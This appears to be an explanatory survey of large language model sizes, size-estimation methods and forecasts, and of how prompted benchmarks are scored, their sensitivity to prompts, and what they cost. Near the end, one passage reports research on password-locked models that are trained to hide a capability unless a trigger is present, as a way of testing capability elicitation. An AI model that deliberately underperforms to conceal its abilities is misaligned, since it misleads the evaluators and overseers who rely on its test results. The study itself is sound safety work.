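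DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters in its main network and 196 billion more in a component called Engram, which consists of tables of stored vectors. The model looks up only a few of these vectors at a time. DeepSeek writes that V4.1-Flash matches V4-Pro in knowledge, reasoning and coding before fine-tuning, with a third of the total parameters and a quarter of the active ones. The total is a third of V4-Pro's if Engram is excluded and 47% if it is included. V4.1-Flash has two active counts, 8 billion and 16 billion, which are a sixth and a third of V4-Pro's 49 billion, and their average is about a quarter.

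The active count has also become a worse guide to how much arithmetic a model needs, because models now handle much longer texts. For GPT-3, the step in which attention compares tokens added 1.4% to the arithmetic. By the same formula, if a model as wide as DeepSeek-V3 read a million tokens, this step would take about twelve times as much arithmetic as everything else. Developers have therefore redesigned attention to compare far fewer tokens. DeepSeek calculates that at a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% as much arithmetic per token as V3.2, a 2025 version of V3, even though V4-Pro has a third more active parameters.

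### How fast did models grow?

The answer depends on which parameters one counts and which models one picks as the start and end.

| Comparison | Parameters | Period | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total, Switch to Kimi K3 | 1.6 trillion to 2.8 trillion | January 2021 to July 2026 | 11% a year |
| Total, DeepSeek-V3 to Kimi K3 | 671 billion to 2.8 trillion | December 2024 to July 2026 | 2.5-fold a year |
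| Active, DeepSeek-V3 to Kimi K3 | 37 billion to 104 billion | December 2024 to July 2026 | 1.9-fold a year |
| Total, DeepSeek-V3 to Mistral Large 4 | 671 billion to 1 trillion | December 2024 to October 2026 | 25% a year |
| Active, PaLM to Kimi K3 | 540 billion to 104 billion | April 2022 to July 2026 | falls 32% a year |

The record for total parameters has barely increased in the five and a half years since Switch. But Switch and Kimi K3 have little in common besides their design, because Google built Switch to test a method, while Kimi K3 is a general-purpose model that people use by prompting.

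The 2.5-fold annual rate, a doubling about every nine months, is based on models of the same kind but ends with the largest one. Ending with V4-Pro instead gives a doubling about every 13 months. The active parameter count has grown even less steadily. It rose by only a third in the 16 months from V3 to V4-Pro, but more than tripled in the year from Kimi K2 to K3, growing faster than the total count.

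The largest open-weight models seem to have roughly doubled in total size each year since the end of 2024, though this estimate is based on only a few models. That is far slower than the eightfold annual growth of 2018 to 2022.

Newer models also continued to beat larger, older ones. DeepSeek reports that V4-Flash, with 284 billion total and 13 billion active parameters, does better on most benchmarks than V3.2, which has more than twice as many parameters in total. DeepSeek trained V4-Flash with better methods and on 32 trillion tokens of text, twice as many as it used for V3.

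### Estimating a model's size from what it knows

Of the leading US developers, only xAI has talked openly about model size. Elon Musk said in November 2025 that Grok 3 and Grok 4 had about 3 trillion parameters and that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion. The sizes he gave for the models after Grok 4 were smaller at first and then rose again.

In April 2026, Li, of the start-up Pine AI, proposed estimating a closed model's size from how many obscure facts it can recall. A model can calculate the answer to an arithmetic problem, but it must have stored a fact such as the year a minor museum opened. Experiments suggest that a parameter can hold only about 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge, so a model that recalls many obscure facts must be large.

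The method works as follows:

1. Write 1,400 questions. The largest group, 557, came from Wikidata, a public database, and covered such things as the founding years of universities and bridges. Another 345 asked for a computer scientist's field and one piece of their work. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote 401, mostly easy ones.
2. Sort them into seven tiers of 200 by difficulty, using six models of increasing size. A question belongs to the third tier, for example, if the third model answers it and the second doesn't. The seventh tier is for questions that none of the six can answer.
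3. Test open-weight models of known size and average each one's scores over the seven tiers.
4. Fit a straight line to the scores against the logarithm of total parameters.
5. Test a closed model and read its size off the line.

In the first version of the paper, the line fitted 89 open models well (R² of 0.917) and gave an estimate of about 9.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5. That estimate spread widely on social media.

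### The dispute over GPT-5.5

Two researchers reran the released code and found two problems, one of them in the scoring. A right answer earned a point, a wrong answer lost a point, and declining to answer earned nothing. Small models guess a lot, so their average on the hard tiers could fall below zero. The paper stated that such averages stayed negative, but the code replaced them with zero.

This raised the scores of small models and flattened the line, so the same increase in score corresponded to a larger increase in size. A model that scored ten points higher was estimated to be 4.8 times larger with the zeros and 2.3 times larger without them. GPT-5.5 lay beyond the largest open model on the line, so the error strongly affected its estimate.

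The other problem was that 131 questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. A quarter of the questions about computer scientists used a name shared by at least two well-cited researchers.

After correcting both problems, the researchers estimated GPT-5.5 at about 1.5 trillion parameters, with a 90% range of 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. They took the sixfold drop as a sign that the method was too sensitive to the choices behind it, and did not present the new figure as the model's true size. The corrected line also fitted the open models less well and still made large errors on models of known size. It put Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters, at 680 billion, while the original line put it at 3.1 trillion.

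The author accepted the criticism. He replied that AI agents had generated the paper, code and data in about four days, that he had published it too early, and that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. When he recalculated the results under twelve combinations of scoring rules and reference models, the estimates for GPT-5.5 ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters.

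The revised paper does not deduct points for wrong answers, drops 89 faulty questions and uses 93 open models. It estimates that GPT-5.5 has about 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. On its fitted line, ten times as many parameters add 15.9 points, so a five-point error roughly doubles or halves an estimate. Only two of the open models have more than about a trillion parameters, so the estimates for the largest closed models are the least certain.

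| Model | Estimated total parameters | 90% range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.7 trillion | 1.5 to 15.1 trillion |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.5 trillion | 1.1 to 11.2 trillion |
| Grok 3 | 2.1 trillion | 0.6 to 6.6 trillion |
| Grok 4 | 2.0 trillion | 0.6 to 6.3 trillion |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.7 trillion | 0.2 to 2.2 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.2 trillion | 0.1 to 0.8 trillion |

Musk's figures for Grok provide a rough check on the estimates. His 3 trillion for Grok 3 and Grok 4 falls within the estimated ranges for both, and the estimate for Grok 4.20 is a third of that for Grok 4, in line with the smaller sizes he gave for later models. The estimate for Opus 4.8 is probably far too low. Without thinking time, the estimates for Anthropic's Opus models fell from 1.3 trillion for version 4.6 to 540 billion for 4.7 and 240 billion for 4.8. Li attributes the drop to the newer versions declining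 to answer more often, which the method counts the same as not knowing. For cautious models the method gives at best a lower limit.

Other findings have held up better. Models of a given size have become much better at reasoning and coding but don't seem to know more obscure facts. By one estimate, the number of parameters needed for a given level of other skills halves every three and a half months. If factual knowledge had improved as fast, scores at a given size should have risen by about 1.3 points a month. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, they rose by 0.13 points a month, which is indistinguishable from zero. The researchers who had found the errors got the same result however they varied the analysis.

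DeepSeek has seen a similar difference within one family of models. V4-Flash scores lower than V4-Pro on tests of knowledge, which DeepSeek attributes to its smaller size, but does about as well on reasoning when given more time to think. V4.1-Flash fits Li's results less well. It has 552 billion parameters to V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion, so by the revised line it should score about 7 points lower, or 5 with Engram included, yet DeepSeek reports that the two models are about equal in knowledge. DeepSeek used different tests, which may contain fewer obscure facts.

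The finding that total parameters predict factual knowledge better than active parameters also held up, but the R² values exaggerate the difference. Most of the mixture-of-experts models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, and this narrow range lowers the R² for active parameters. In the first version of the paper, the typical error in predicting a model's size was 1.69-fold with active parameters and 1.49-fold with total parameters.

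Two other methods for estimating model size appeared in 2026. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* sets lower limits on parameter counts. The limits held for all 16 open mixture-of-experts models tested, and they suggest that some companies' models have grown much more than others'. The second method uses the probabilities a model's interface returns and the time the model takes to produce its first token. It estimates the sizes of open models above 3 billion parameters to within about 53%.

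### Nesov's forecast from hardware

Vladimir Nesov instead estimated how large a model the available chips could train and run. In 2026 Nesov forecast that the largest models would have about 10 trillion total parameters that year and 240 trillion in 2028. The forecast compares the largest model that chips can run at a useful speed with the best model for the available training compute.

For running a model, the limit is how fast a card can read its own memory. Nesov assumes that users want up to 80 tokens a second and that speculative decoding, in which a quick method drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once, triples the speed. The model then has 3/80 of a second, or 37.5 milliseconds, for each pass through its parameters.

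A rack of Nvidia's GB200 cards has just under 14 TB of memory. Reading all of a card's memory takes 24 milliseconds. Half of the memory holds the model and the other half holds saved results from the users' texts. When several racks each hold some of the layers, a pass takes 12 milliseconds per rack to read the parameters, plus 12 in total to read the saved results. Two racks need 36 milliseconds and three need 48, so two is the limit. At 4 bits per parameter, half the memory of two racks holds about 27 trillion parameters.

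For training, Nesov uses an estimate of the compute each company will have and a best ratio of tokens to active parameters. The ratio starts from Meta's 40 tokens per parameter for the dense Llama 3. Based on an experimental study of mixture-of-experts models, Nesov triples it for models with eight times as many total parameters as active ones, and multiplies it by six for models with thirty times as many.

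| | 2026 | 2028 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute | 1.3×10²⁷ FLOP | 2×10²⁸ FLOP |
| Total ÷ active parameters | 8 | 30 |
| Best number of tokens per active parameter | 120 | 240 |
| Best active parameters, given enough text | 1.3 trillion | 3.7 trillion |
| Text this would need | 160 trillion tokens | 900 trillion tokens |
| Active parameters with 200 trillion tokens of text | 1.3 trillion | 7.9 trillion |
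| Total parameters | 10 trillion | 240 trillion |
| Largest model the hardware can run | 20 to 27 trillion | 442 trillion |

For 2028, the formula for training compute gives a best active parameter count of N = √(2×10²⁸ / (6 × 240)) ≈ 3.7 trillion. At 240 tokens per active parameter, training would need 900 trillion tokens, but Nesov assumes that only 200 trillion tokens of unique text exist, 4.5 times too few. Nesov makes up the shortfall equally with 2.1 times as many active parameters and 2.1 passes over the text. This gives 7.9 trillion active parameters and thirty times as many in total, about 240 trillion.

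The same reasoning would explain why the models of 2024 were smaller. The compute available then would have suited a model of about 4 trillion total parameters, but the servers could run models of only 1.1 to 1.3 trillion at a good speed. Larger racks have since removed that limit. Nesov estimates that the 2028 model would cost only about 3.3 times as much per input token as the 2026 one, because that cost depends mostly on active parameters.

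### Objections to the forecast

More compute accounts for less than half of the 24-fold jump in stored parameters from 2026 to 2028. Fifteen times the compute, together with the higher token ratio, raises active parameters only 2.8-fold. The shortage of text multiplies the total by another 2.1, and the move from eight to thirty stored parameters per active parameter multiplies it by 3.75. If companies kept that ratio at eight, the same calculation would give about 75 trillion parameters in 2028, or about 42 trillion if text were also plentiful.

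Critics have objected that the best number of tokens per parameter probably rises with compute, as the Farseer scaling law predicts. Nesov doesn't trust that law at these budgets because it comes from experiments of up to about 3×10²¹ FLOP, several million times smaller. The disagreement matters less when text is scarce. Doubling the tokens per parameter then shrinks the 2028 model by only 16%, because the greater shortage of text pushes its size back up.

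The supply of text matters more. One critic pointed out that the companies may have far more than 200 trillion tokens, including images, video and code from their users. With 400 trillion tokens, the 2028 model would have about 170 trillion parameters.

It is also unclear whether storing so many more parameters than a model uses helps when training text has to be repeated. Nesov accepts that the benefit shrinks when text is scarce. Jha and colleagues found that mixture-of-experts models began to do worse at about four repetitions. Nesov's forecast 2028 model would be trained on its text about twice, which is within that limit, but his 2031 model, with 1.4 quadrillion parameters, would be trained on its text almost four times. The models that Jha and colleagues trained stored at most about nine times as many parameters as they used, so the results may understate the problem at a ratio of thirty.

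The forecast depends on Nvidia's planned Rubin Ultra cards, which companies did not yet have in 2026. The limit of 442 trillion assumes racks of these cards, and some readers pointed to reports of delays. Nesov's limit for the previous generation of cards is 83 trillion, so a delay would rule out a model of 240 trillion at that speed.

Nobody outside the companies can check the forecast for 2026 either. Ten trillion parameters is within Li's revised ranges for GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, but near the top of both, and it is above the range the two researchers calculated for GPT-5.5. The open models provide little evidence for the forecast. The largest, Kimi K3, uses about a twelfth of the forecast's 1.3 trillion active parameters. Nesov attributes this to Chinese developers having less compute for training and running models, which leads them to keep the active count low and store many more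 parameters than they use.

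## 2021 to 2026: evaluating large models by prompting

In 2018 a GLUE score reflected both the pretrained model and how its developers had fine-tuned it. After GPT-3, researchers compared large models mostly by giving them the same prompts and scoring their responses. Evaluators no longer needed a labelled training set, but they had to choose the wording of the prompt, the examples in it and the rule for scoring answers. Each choice can change a score by tens of points.

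### One question, scored two ways

A prompted multiple-choice test gives the model text like this, with one solved question and one to answer:

```
The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about astronomy.

Which planet is the largest?
A. Mars
B. Saturn
C. Jupiter
D. Neptune
Answer: C

Which planet has the shortest year?
A. Venus
B. Mercury
C. Mars
D. Earth
Answer:
```

Suppose the model gives these probabilities for the next token (the numbers are invented):

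| Next token | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| The | 35% |
| Mercury | 20% |
| B | 12% |
| A | 8% |
| C | 3% |
| D | 2% |
| All others | 20% |

Letter comparison looks only at the four letters. B is the most probable of them, so the model gets the point.

The alternative is to let the model write and then read its answer. If it always picks the most probable token, it starts with "The". It may go on to write "The answer is Mercury", which a person would accept but a program expecting a single letter would mark wrong. Or it may write "The answer is A", which both would mark wrong. Letter comparison and the written answer then give different results for the same model and question, because the letter probabilities only describe an answer that begins with a letter.

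Solved questions in the prompt reduce the disagreement by making the model more likely to produce a letter next. This is one reason evaluators usually include five before each new question.

Some evaluators instead compare the probabilities of whole answers, such as "B. Mercury". The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so longer answers tend to have lower probabilities. An answer of three tokens at 50% each has a probability of 12.5% and loses to a one-token answer at 20%. Some of these evaluators use the product, while others average the logarithms of the token probabilities, which would make the longer answer win here.

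These differences caused public confusion in 2023, when Meta's LLaMA scored much lower on Hugging Face's leaderboard than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes running three programs that were all meant to compute scores on MMLU, the set of exam questions in 57 subjects. Their prompts differed by a few words, and their scoring rules differed more.

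| Model | Letters compared | Letter written | Whole answers compared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA, 65 billion | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA, 30 billion | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon, 40 billion | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| GPT-NeoX, 20 billion | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

Falcon ranked third of these four models under two of the rules and first under the other. The leaderboard's software later switched to comparing letters, as the original MMLU program does.

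The first two columns agree closely because these models had not been tuned to hold conversations. Chat models behave differently. Wang, Ma and colleagues (*My Answer is C*, 2024) gave six chat models MMLU questions and told them to answer with only a single letter. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, the most probable letter differed from the written answer on 51.4% of questions. The model scored 41.0% on its written answers and 34.9% on letter comparison. The gap shrank with size, and for the 70-billion-parameter version the two answers differed on 13.2% of questions and the scores were 55.6% and 53.9%.

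Some of the disagreement came from refusals. The small Llama 2 model declined to answer every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject, though its letter probabilities still produced a score. Prompt format also contributed. In a separate test on opinion surveys, Wang and colleagues included in the prompt a dummy example whose answer was C. Comparing letter probabilities then selected C for the 70-billion-parameter model about 85% of the time, while its written answers were spread more evenly.

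Researchers still disagree about which rule to use. *Look at the Text* (2024) recommends reading the written answer because it changed less when the questions were altered in ways that should not matter. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) uses letter comparison, on the grounds that it measures what a model knows rather than how well it follows a format.

### MMLU and BIG-bench

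Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, designed MMLU to test models without fine-tuning them on it. Students collected 15,908 questions from practice exams and other free sources, in subjects from elementary mathematics to professional law. Each subject has at least 100 test questions and five solved ones for the prompt, but no training set like GLUE's. Online workers without special training answered 34.5% correctly, and the team estimated that experts would reach about 90%.

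GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Its versions with 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters scored between 24.9% and 26.0%, where guessing gives 25%. Although this looked like an ability that appears only in very large models, the 13-billion-parameter version's low score was probably due at least as much to the test's format as to its subject matter. That version had answered 57.5% of TriviaQA's quiz questions correctly in Brown and colleagues' tests, so it could recall many facts.

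Later evidence supports that explanation. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-NeoX-20B on easy school science questions. It scored 26.5% when it had to choose a letter and 72.4% when they compared the probabilities of the answers' text, with no list of options in the prompt. They read the model's outputs and found that it was failing to follow the lettered format. They note that if lettered questions had been the standard from the start, the model's developers might well have concluded that their training data was worthless.

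BIG-bench, by contrast, took contributions by open invitation. *Beyond the Imitation Game* (Srivastava et al., 2022) describes it as a collection of just over 200 tasks from about 450 contributors, who aimed for problems they thought current models could not solve. Most tasks are lists of inputs and correct outputs, and the rest are small programs that can question a model over several rounds. This variety makes BIG-bench broad but uneven, and developers have often reported results on only some of the tasks. DeepMind, for example, compared Chinchilla and Gopher on 62 of them.

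### The EleutherAI harness and HELM

EleutherAI's evaluation harness is a piece of software for running other people's benchmarks. Each task has a short configuration file, which specifies four things:

- where the questions come from
- how to turn a question into a prompt
- whether the model should return text or probabilities
- how to turn the responses into a score

Any model that can return text or probabilities can then be tested on any task, and changing the prompt takes one line. Many benchmarks were written before prompting became common, so they have no official prompting method. For these, EleutherAI follows the procedure most model developers use. Biderman and colleagues explain that model developers are harder to persuade than evaluators, and that outsiders often cannot rerun the developers' models and have to match their published method.

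Small choices in evaluation software affect scores. MMLU has more questions on some subjects than others, so averaging over subjects instead of questions shifts the result by several points. The harness also reports the uncertainty due to the limited number of questions. For a model that gets half the answers right, the 95% range is about ±0.8 points on MMLU's 14,000 test questions. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, it is almost ±8 points, which is larger than many of the improvements developers announce.

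*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM; Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022), from Stanford University, standardised the tests used to evaluate models. Models had previously been tested, on average, on only 17.9% of HELM's 16 core uses, such as answering questions and summarising. Google's T5 and a 52-billion-parameter model from Anthropic had not been tested on any of the same datasets. When models had been tested on the same dataset, some results came from fine-tuning and others from prompting.

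Stanford's "Holistic Evaluation of Language Models" (2022) tested 30 models from 12 organisations on 42 tests, with the same five examples in the prompt for every model. This raised the average share of the core tests on which each model had been evaluated from 17.9% to 96.0%. The study measured accuracy and six other qualities, including fairness, speed, whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right, and how much typing errors and similar changes to the input affect its accuracy. On one reading test, such changes reduced the score of the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG from 72.6% to 38.9%. Anthropic's model, which was a tenth of that size but tuned to follow instructions, was among the three most accurate.

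The full HELM evaluation took 4,939 runs, 17.4 million queries and 12.2 billion tokens. It cost $38,001 in fees for commercial models and used about 19,500 GPU-hours for the open ones. At $2 to $4 an hour, the GPU time would add $39,000 to $78,000. Training BLOOM took far more computing, and HELM's GPU-hours were under 2% of that total, but few university groups could afford such an evaluation regularly. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) used HELM Lite, a shorter version with ten tests, because the full suite required too much computing.

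*Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (Mai and Liang, 2024) reports Stanford's retest of 25 models with one standard prompt. The test had to use the models' written answers because services such as Anthropic's no longer returned token probabilities. All eight closed models scored between 1.4 and 5.0 points lower than their developers had reported, while 16 of the 17 open-weight models came within two points of the published figure. Developers of closed models may have chosen prompts that suited their models, and outsiders could not always reproduce those prompts. Google had compared Gemini Ultra's 90.04%, obtained by sampling several chains of reasoning, with GPT-4's 86.4%, obtained with an ordinary five-example prompt. Gemini Ultra scored 83.7% with the ordinary prompt.

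### How much the prompt mattered from 2021 to 2023

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, gave the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 four labelled film reviews and asked it to classify others. With the same four reviews in a different order, its accuracy went from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%. They identified three biases behind this:

- The model tends to repeat the most common label in the prompt.
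- It favours labels near the end. After three positive reviews and one negative, it called nearly 90% of new reviews negative.
- It prefers words that are common in its training text. When sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 equally common topics, GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

These biases mostly shift the probabilities in a constant direction, so an evaluator can measure the shift and remove it. Zhao and colleagues replaced the new review with "N/A", which is neither positive nor negative. In one case the model still gave "positive" 61.8% and "negative" 38.2%. If a real review then gets 60% for "positive" and 40% for "negative", dividing by the baseline gives 0.60/0.618 = 0.97 and 0.40/0.382 = 1.05, so the corrected answer is "negative". This correction, which they called calibration, raised accuracy by up to 30 points.

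In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tested all 24 orders of four examples on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of several sizes. Good orders did not carry over from one model to another. One order gave 88.7% accuracy with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 but 51.6% with the next smaller version, and the rankings of orders for the 2.7-billion and 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 models were almost unrelated. Results varied less with larger models, but the improvement depended on the task. On film reviews, the standard deviation of accuracy across prompts was 10.7 points for the 2.7-billion GPT-3 and 0.6 for the 175-billion version. On telling opinions from facts, it was still 7.3 for the largest model. Because of the price, the researchers tested that model on only 24 prompts per task instead of 120.

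Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) showed in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* that changing a prompt's layout without changing its meaning could move the accuracy of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 by up to 76 points. The effect persisted in larger models, with more examples in the prompt, and after instruction tuning. How well a format worked for one model was a poor guide to how well it worked for another, so a comparison that uses one arbitrary format can favour one model by accident.

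### How much it matters now

For reasoning models, the wording of the prompt now seems to matter little on exam questions. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight of them 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test, using three prompts. One asked for the answer, another told the model to act as an expert tutor and follow a prescribed method, and the last required only a single letter.

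| Model | Plain question | Expert persona and method | Letter only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 98.8 | 98.6 | 98.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6 | 97.8 | 98.2 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.2 | 96.5 | 97.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill, 7 billion | 56.7 | 57.9 | 56.6 |

A model that is right 98% of the time has little room to vary, but the 7-billion-parameter model had plenty of room and its accuracy moved by only 1.3 points. Ku also shows that a small test can make a model look more sensitive to the prompt than it is. On a single exam of 77 questions, another small model's accuracy ranged from 53.2% to 70.1% depending on the prompt, but on the 1,037 questions the difference was 1.5 points.

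The order of examples still affects accuracy, though less than in the worst cases of 2021. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested open-weight models with up to 27 billion parameters and OpenAI's small GPT-5 nano on sorting, knowledge and mathematics tasks. The standard deviation of accuracy averaged 2.0 points when the same examples were reordered and 2.3 points when they were replaced. A standard deviation of 2 points typically means a gap of about 6 points between the best and worst of ten orders. GPT-5 nano had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across orders, about the same as open models with 2 billion parameters.

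Other measurements found that a model's score can depend heavily on the set-up. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on the same 3,679 questions under 26 reasonable set-ups, varying the order of the options, the format and the scoring rule. The 31-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 scored between 31% and 89%. The models averaged 75% under the standard set-up, but on average they answered only 60% of the questions correctly under all six orders of the options, 40% under all four formats, and 31% under all three scoring rules. Two of the scoring rules compared the probabilities of whole answers without showing the options.

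The top-ranked model also varied with the set-up. Gemma came first in 16 set-ups, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model in 8, and Mixtral, an older model that ranked eleventh under the standard set-up, in one. Labelling the options with digits instead of letters was enough to swap Gemma and the Qwen model.

Some of this variation may come from the scoring program rather than the model. Parupudi did not separate wrong answers from answers the program could not read. Much of the spread comes from the two rules that compare whole answers, so an evaluator who excluded them as unsuitable for chat models would see less of it. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Hua and colleagues that crude rules for extracting answers cause much of the reported sensitivity. When they had a language model read the answers instead, model rankings became consistent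 across prompts again.

Format can also matter in very long prompts. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) compares prose, plain lists, tables and marked-up text in inputs of hundreds of thousands of tokens. Plain text was the worst format for Claude Haiku at 128,000 tokens and the best for Claude Sonnet 5 at 512,000. At that length, three-quarters of Sonnet 5's wrong answers on marked-up text were statements that it had too little information, so part of the apparent difference in recall was a difference in how often the model attempted an answer.

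These results suggest that the strongest models now understand ordinary requests however they are worded, at least on exams. Scores still depend heavily on how the evaluator extracts an answer, especially for smaller models, and a gap of a few points between two models means little unless the same program evaluated both.

### What a test costs

Comparing the probabilities of the answer letters costs almost nothing in output, because the model produces only one set of probabilities per question. Reasoning before answering costs much more. At the $10 per million output tokens that OpenAI charged for GPT-4o in late 2024, MMLU's 14,000 test questions would cost $700 in output if a model wrote 5,000 hidden tokens before each answer, compared with 14 cents if it wrote a single letter.

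AI agents, which work through a task in many steps, cost even more because the model rereads all its earlier steps each time. If each of 100 steps adds 1,000 tokens, the agent reads about 5 million tokens in total, although the full record is only 100,000 tokens long. Providers charge less for text they have just processed, which reduces the extra cost.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) describes an effort to do for agents what HELM did for language models. It ran nine models on nine benchmarks and published the cost of each run beside its accuracy. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) gives a median cost of about $800 for testing one agent on eight of those benchmarks. GAIA alone, one of the eight, cost up to $2,829 for the most expensive models, before discounts for repeated text.

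Testing models on programming tasks can also be expensive. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that a single pass over SWE-bench Multimodal, a set of programming problems that include images, cost over $2,200 with the most expensive of three leading models, about a seventeenth of the fees Stanford paid for all of HELM in 2022. A pass over the older SWE-bench Verified cost several hundred dollars. Developers who retest an agent dozens of times as they change it pay for every pass.

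Careful testing also requires repeated runs, since agents' behavior varies from run to run. *BABA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that act on behalf of medical patients, runs each model three times on each of 47 simulated cases. With Claude Opus 5 at its highest reasoning setting, the 141 runs cost an estimated $770, or $5.46 each.

Spending more on reasoning does not reliably improve a model's score. *cua-speedrun* (2026) measures agents that operate a computer through its screen. On one benchmark, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 91.6% with both low and medium reasoning, but medium reasoning took twice as long and cost about twice as much. On a harder benchmark, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 59.9% at $2.91 per task, while OpenAI's Astra at high reasoning cost $7.39 per task.

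Running the test environment also adds to evaluation time. *AgentCE-Bench* (2026) calculates that simulated websites took up 34% of the time in one web-browsing test, and simulated customers took up 41% in a customer-service test.

Although the price of a given level of performance has fallen sharply, *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that benchmarking has become more expensive, because evaluators test better models that write much longer reasoning. The average price of running SWE-bench Verified stayed roughly constant, though for some models it reached thousands of dollars. Biderman and colleagues point out that these costs burden independent researchers most, whose results would be more credible than a developer's own.

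Parupudi found that the questions that best separate strong models from weak ones are also the ones whose answers change most with the set-up. Shortening the benchmark to these questions therefore made its top rank less stable. With all 3,679 questions, four different models could come first, depending on the set-up. With 100 random questions the number rose to about 5.1, and with the 100 that best separate the models it rose to about 5.7.

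### Prompted scores as lower bounds

A prompted score is a lower bound on what a model can do, leaving aside lucky guesses and test questions it saw in training. A model that answers badly under one prompt might do better with another prompt or a little training. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for the work of raising that bound.

Better prompting can raise a score considerably, as it did for GPT-NeoX-20B and Gemini Ultra, and so can letting a model think before it answers. When Ku switched off thinking in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, accuracy fell by up to 8 points, mostly on logic questions. Early evidence also suggested that prompting left much of a model's ability unused. Hendrycks and colleagues tested UnifiedQA, an 11-billion-parameter T5 fine-tuned on question-answering datasets other than MMLU. It scored 48.9% on MMLU, five points above the much larger GPT-3 and 23 points above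 GPT-3's 13-billion-parameter version. Those datasets can hardly have taught it the law or medicine that MMLU tests, so the fine-tuning must mostly have helped it use what it had already learned.

Lu and colleagues' results allow a similar comparison. Their table lists GPT-3's average accuracy over many prompts beside the accuracy of a model fine-tuned on each task's full training set. For most tasks, each prompt contained four examples.

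| Task | GPT-3, 2.7 billion | GPT-3, 175 billion | Fine-tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews, positive or negative (SST-2) | 78.0 | 93.9 | 95.0 |
| Film reviews, positive or negative (MR) | 68.0 | 94.6 | 90.8 |
| Opinion or fact | 49.1 | 71.2 | 97.0 |
| Type of question | 55.3 | 72.1 | 97.4 |
| Topic of a news story | 72.9 | 85.1 | 94.7 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 48.6 | 70.8 | 80.9 |

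GPT-3 beat the fine-tuned model on two of the eleven tasks in the full table and trailed it by 1 to 26 points on the others. Because these are different models, the gap doesn't measure how much GPT-3 would have gained from fine-tuning.

To measure how well a method elicits a model's abilities, researchers need a model whose hidden abilities they already know. For *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. Fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations was often enough to recover it fully, and training on one task sometimes unlocked abilities on others. Reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to score answers, often worked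 as well. Fine-tuning was less reliable without good demonstrations, which are likely to be missing when a model is more capable than the people writing them.

This matters most for safety tests, where a developer wants to know the worst a model could help someone do. A low score from a prompt is weak evidence of safety, since the model may have refused or misunderstood. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also train it further. OpenAI therefore fine-tuned the larger of its gpt-oss models to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity before releasing them in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, report that the fine-tuned model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its threshold for high risk. The result contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the models.

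Fine-tuning is an imperfect way to measure a model's abilities because it can add new ones as well as reveal existing ones. A few dozen examples are unlikely to teach a model much, but thousands may. The result is still a lower bound on what the model can do, because another team with more data or better methods could get a higher score. Fine-tuning also requires access to the parameters and enough memory to train them, so outsiders cannot fine-tune most leading closed models, and almost no one can fine-tune open models with a trillion parameters.

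The main argument for prompted tests is that they measure what ordinary users get. Liang and colleagues knew that more elaborate prompts would have raised many of HELM's scores, but they chose simple, general ones to push developers towards models that respond well to plain requests without a special prompt for each task. A person who asks a chatbot a medical question won't fine-tune it first, and if the model misreads the question, its hidden knowledge doesn't help them. For the same reason, Wang and colleagues prefer to evaluate the model's written answer rather than the probabilities it assigns to the answer letters, which users never see.

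A plain prompt and the written answer are the better test for choosing a product, provided the evaluator reads the answers sensibly. Danger is better judged by the highest score a skilled team can reach by any method. How much the two results can differ depends on users' access to the model. The developer of a closed model can limit what its customers train, but anyone with the hardware can change an open-weight model.

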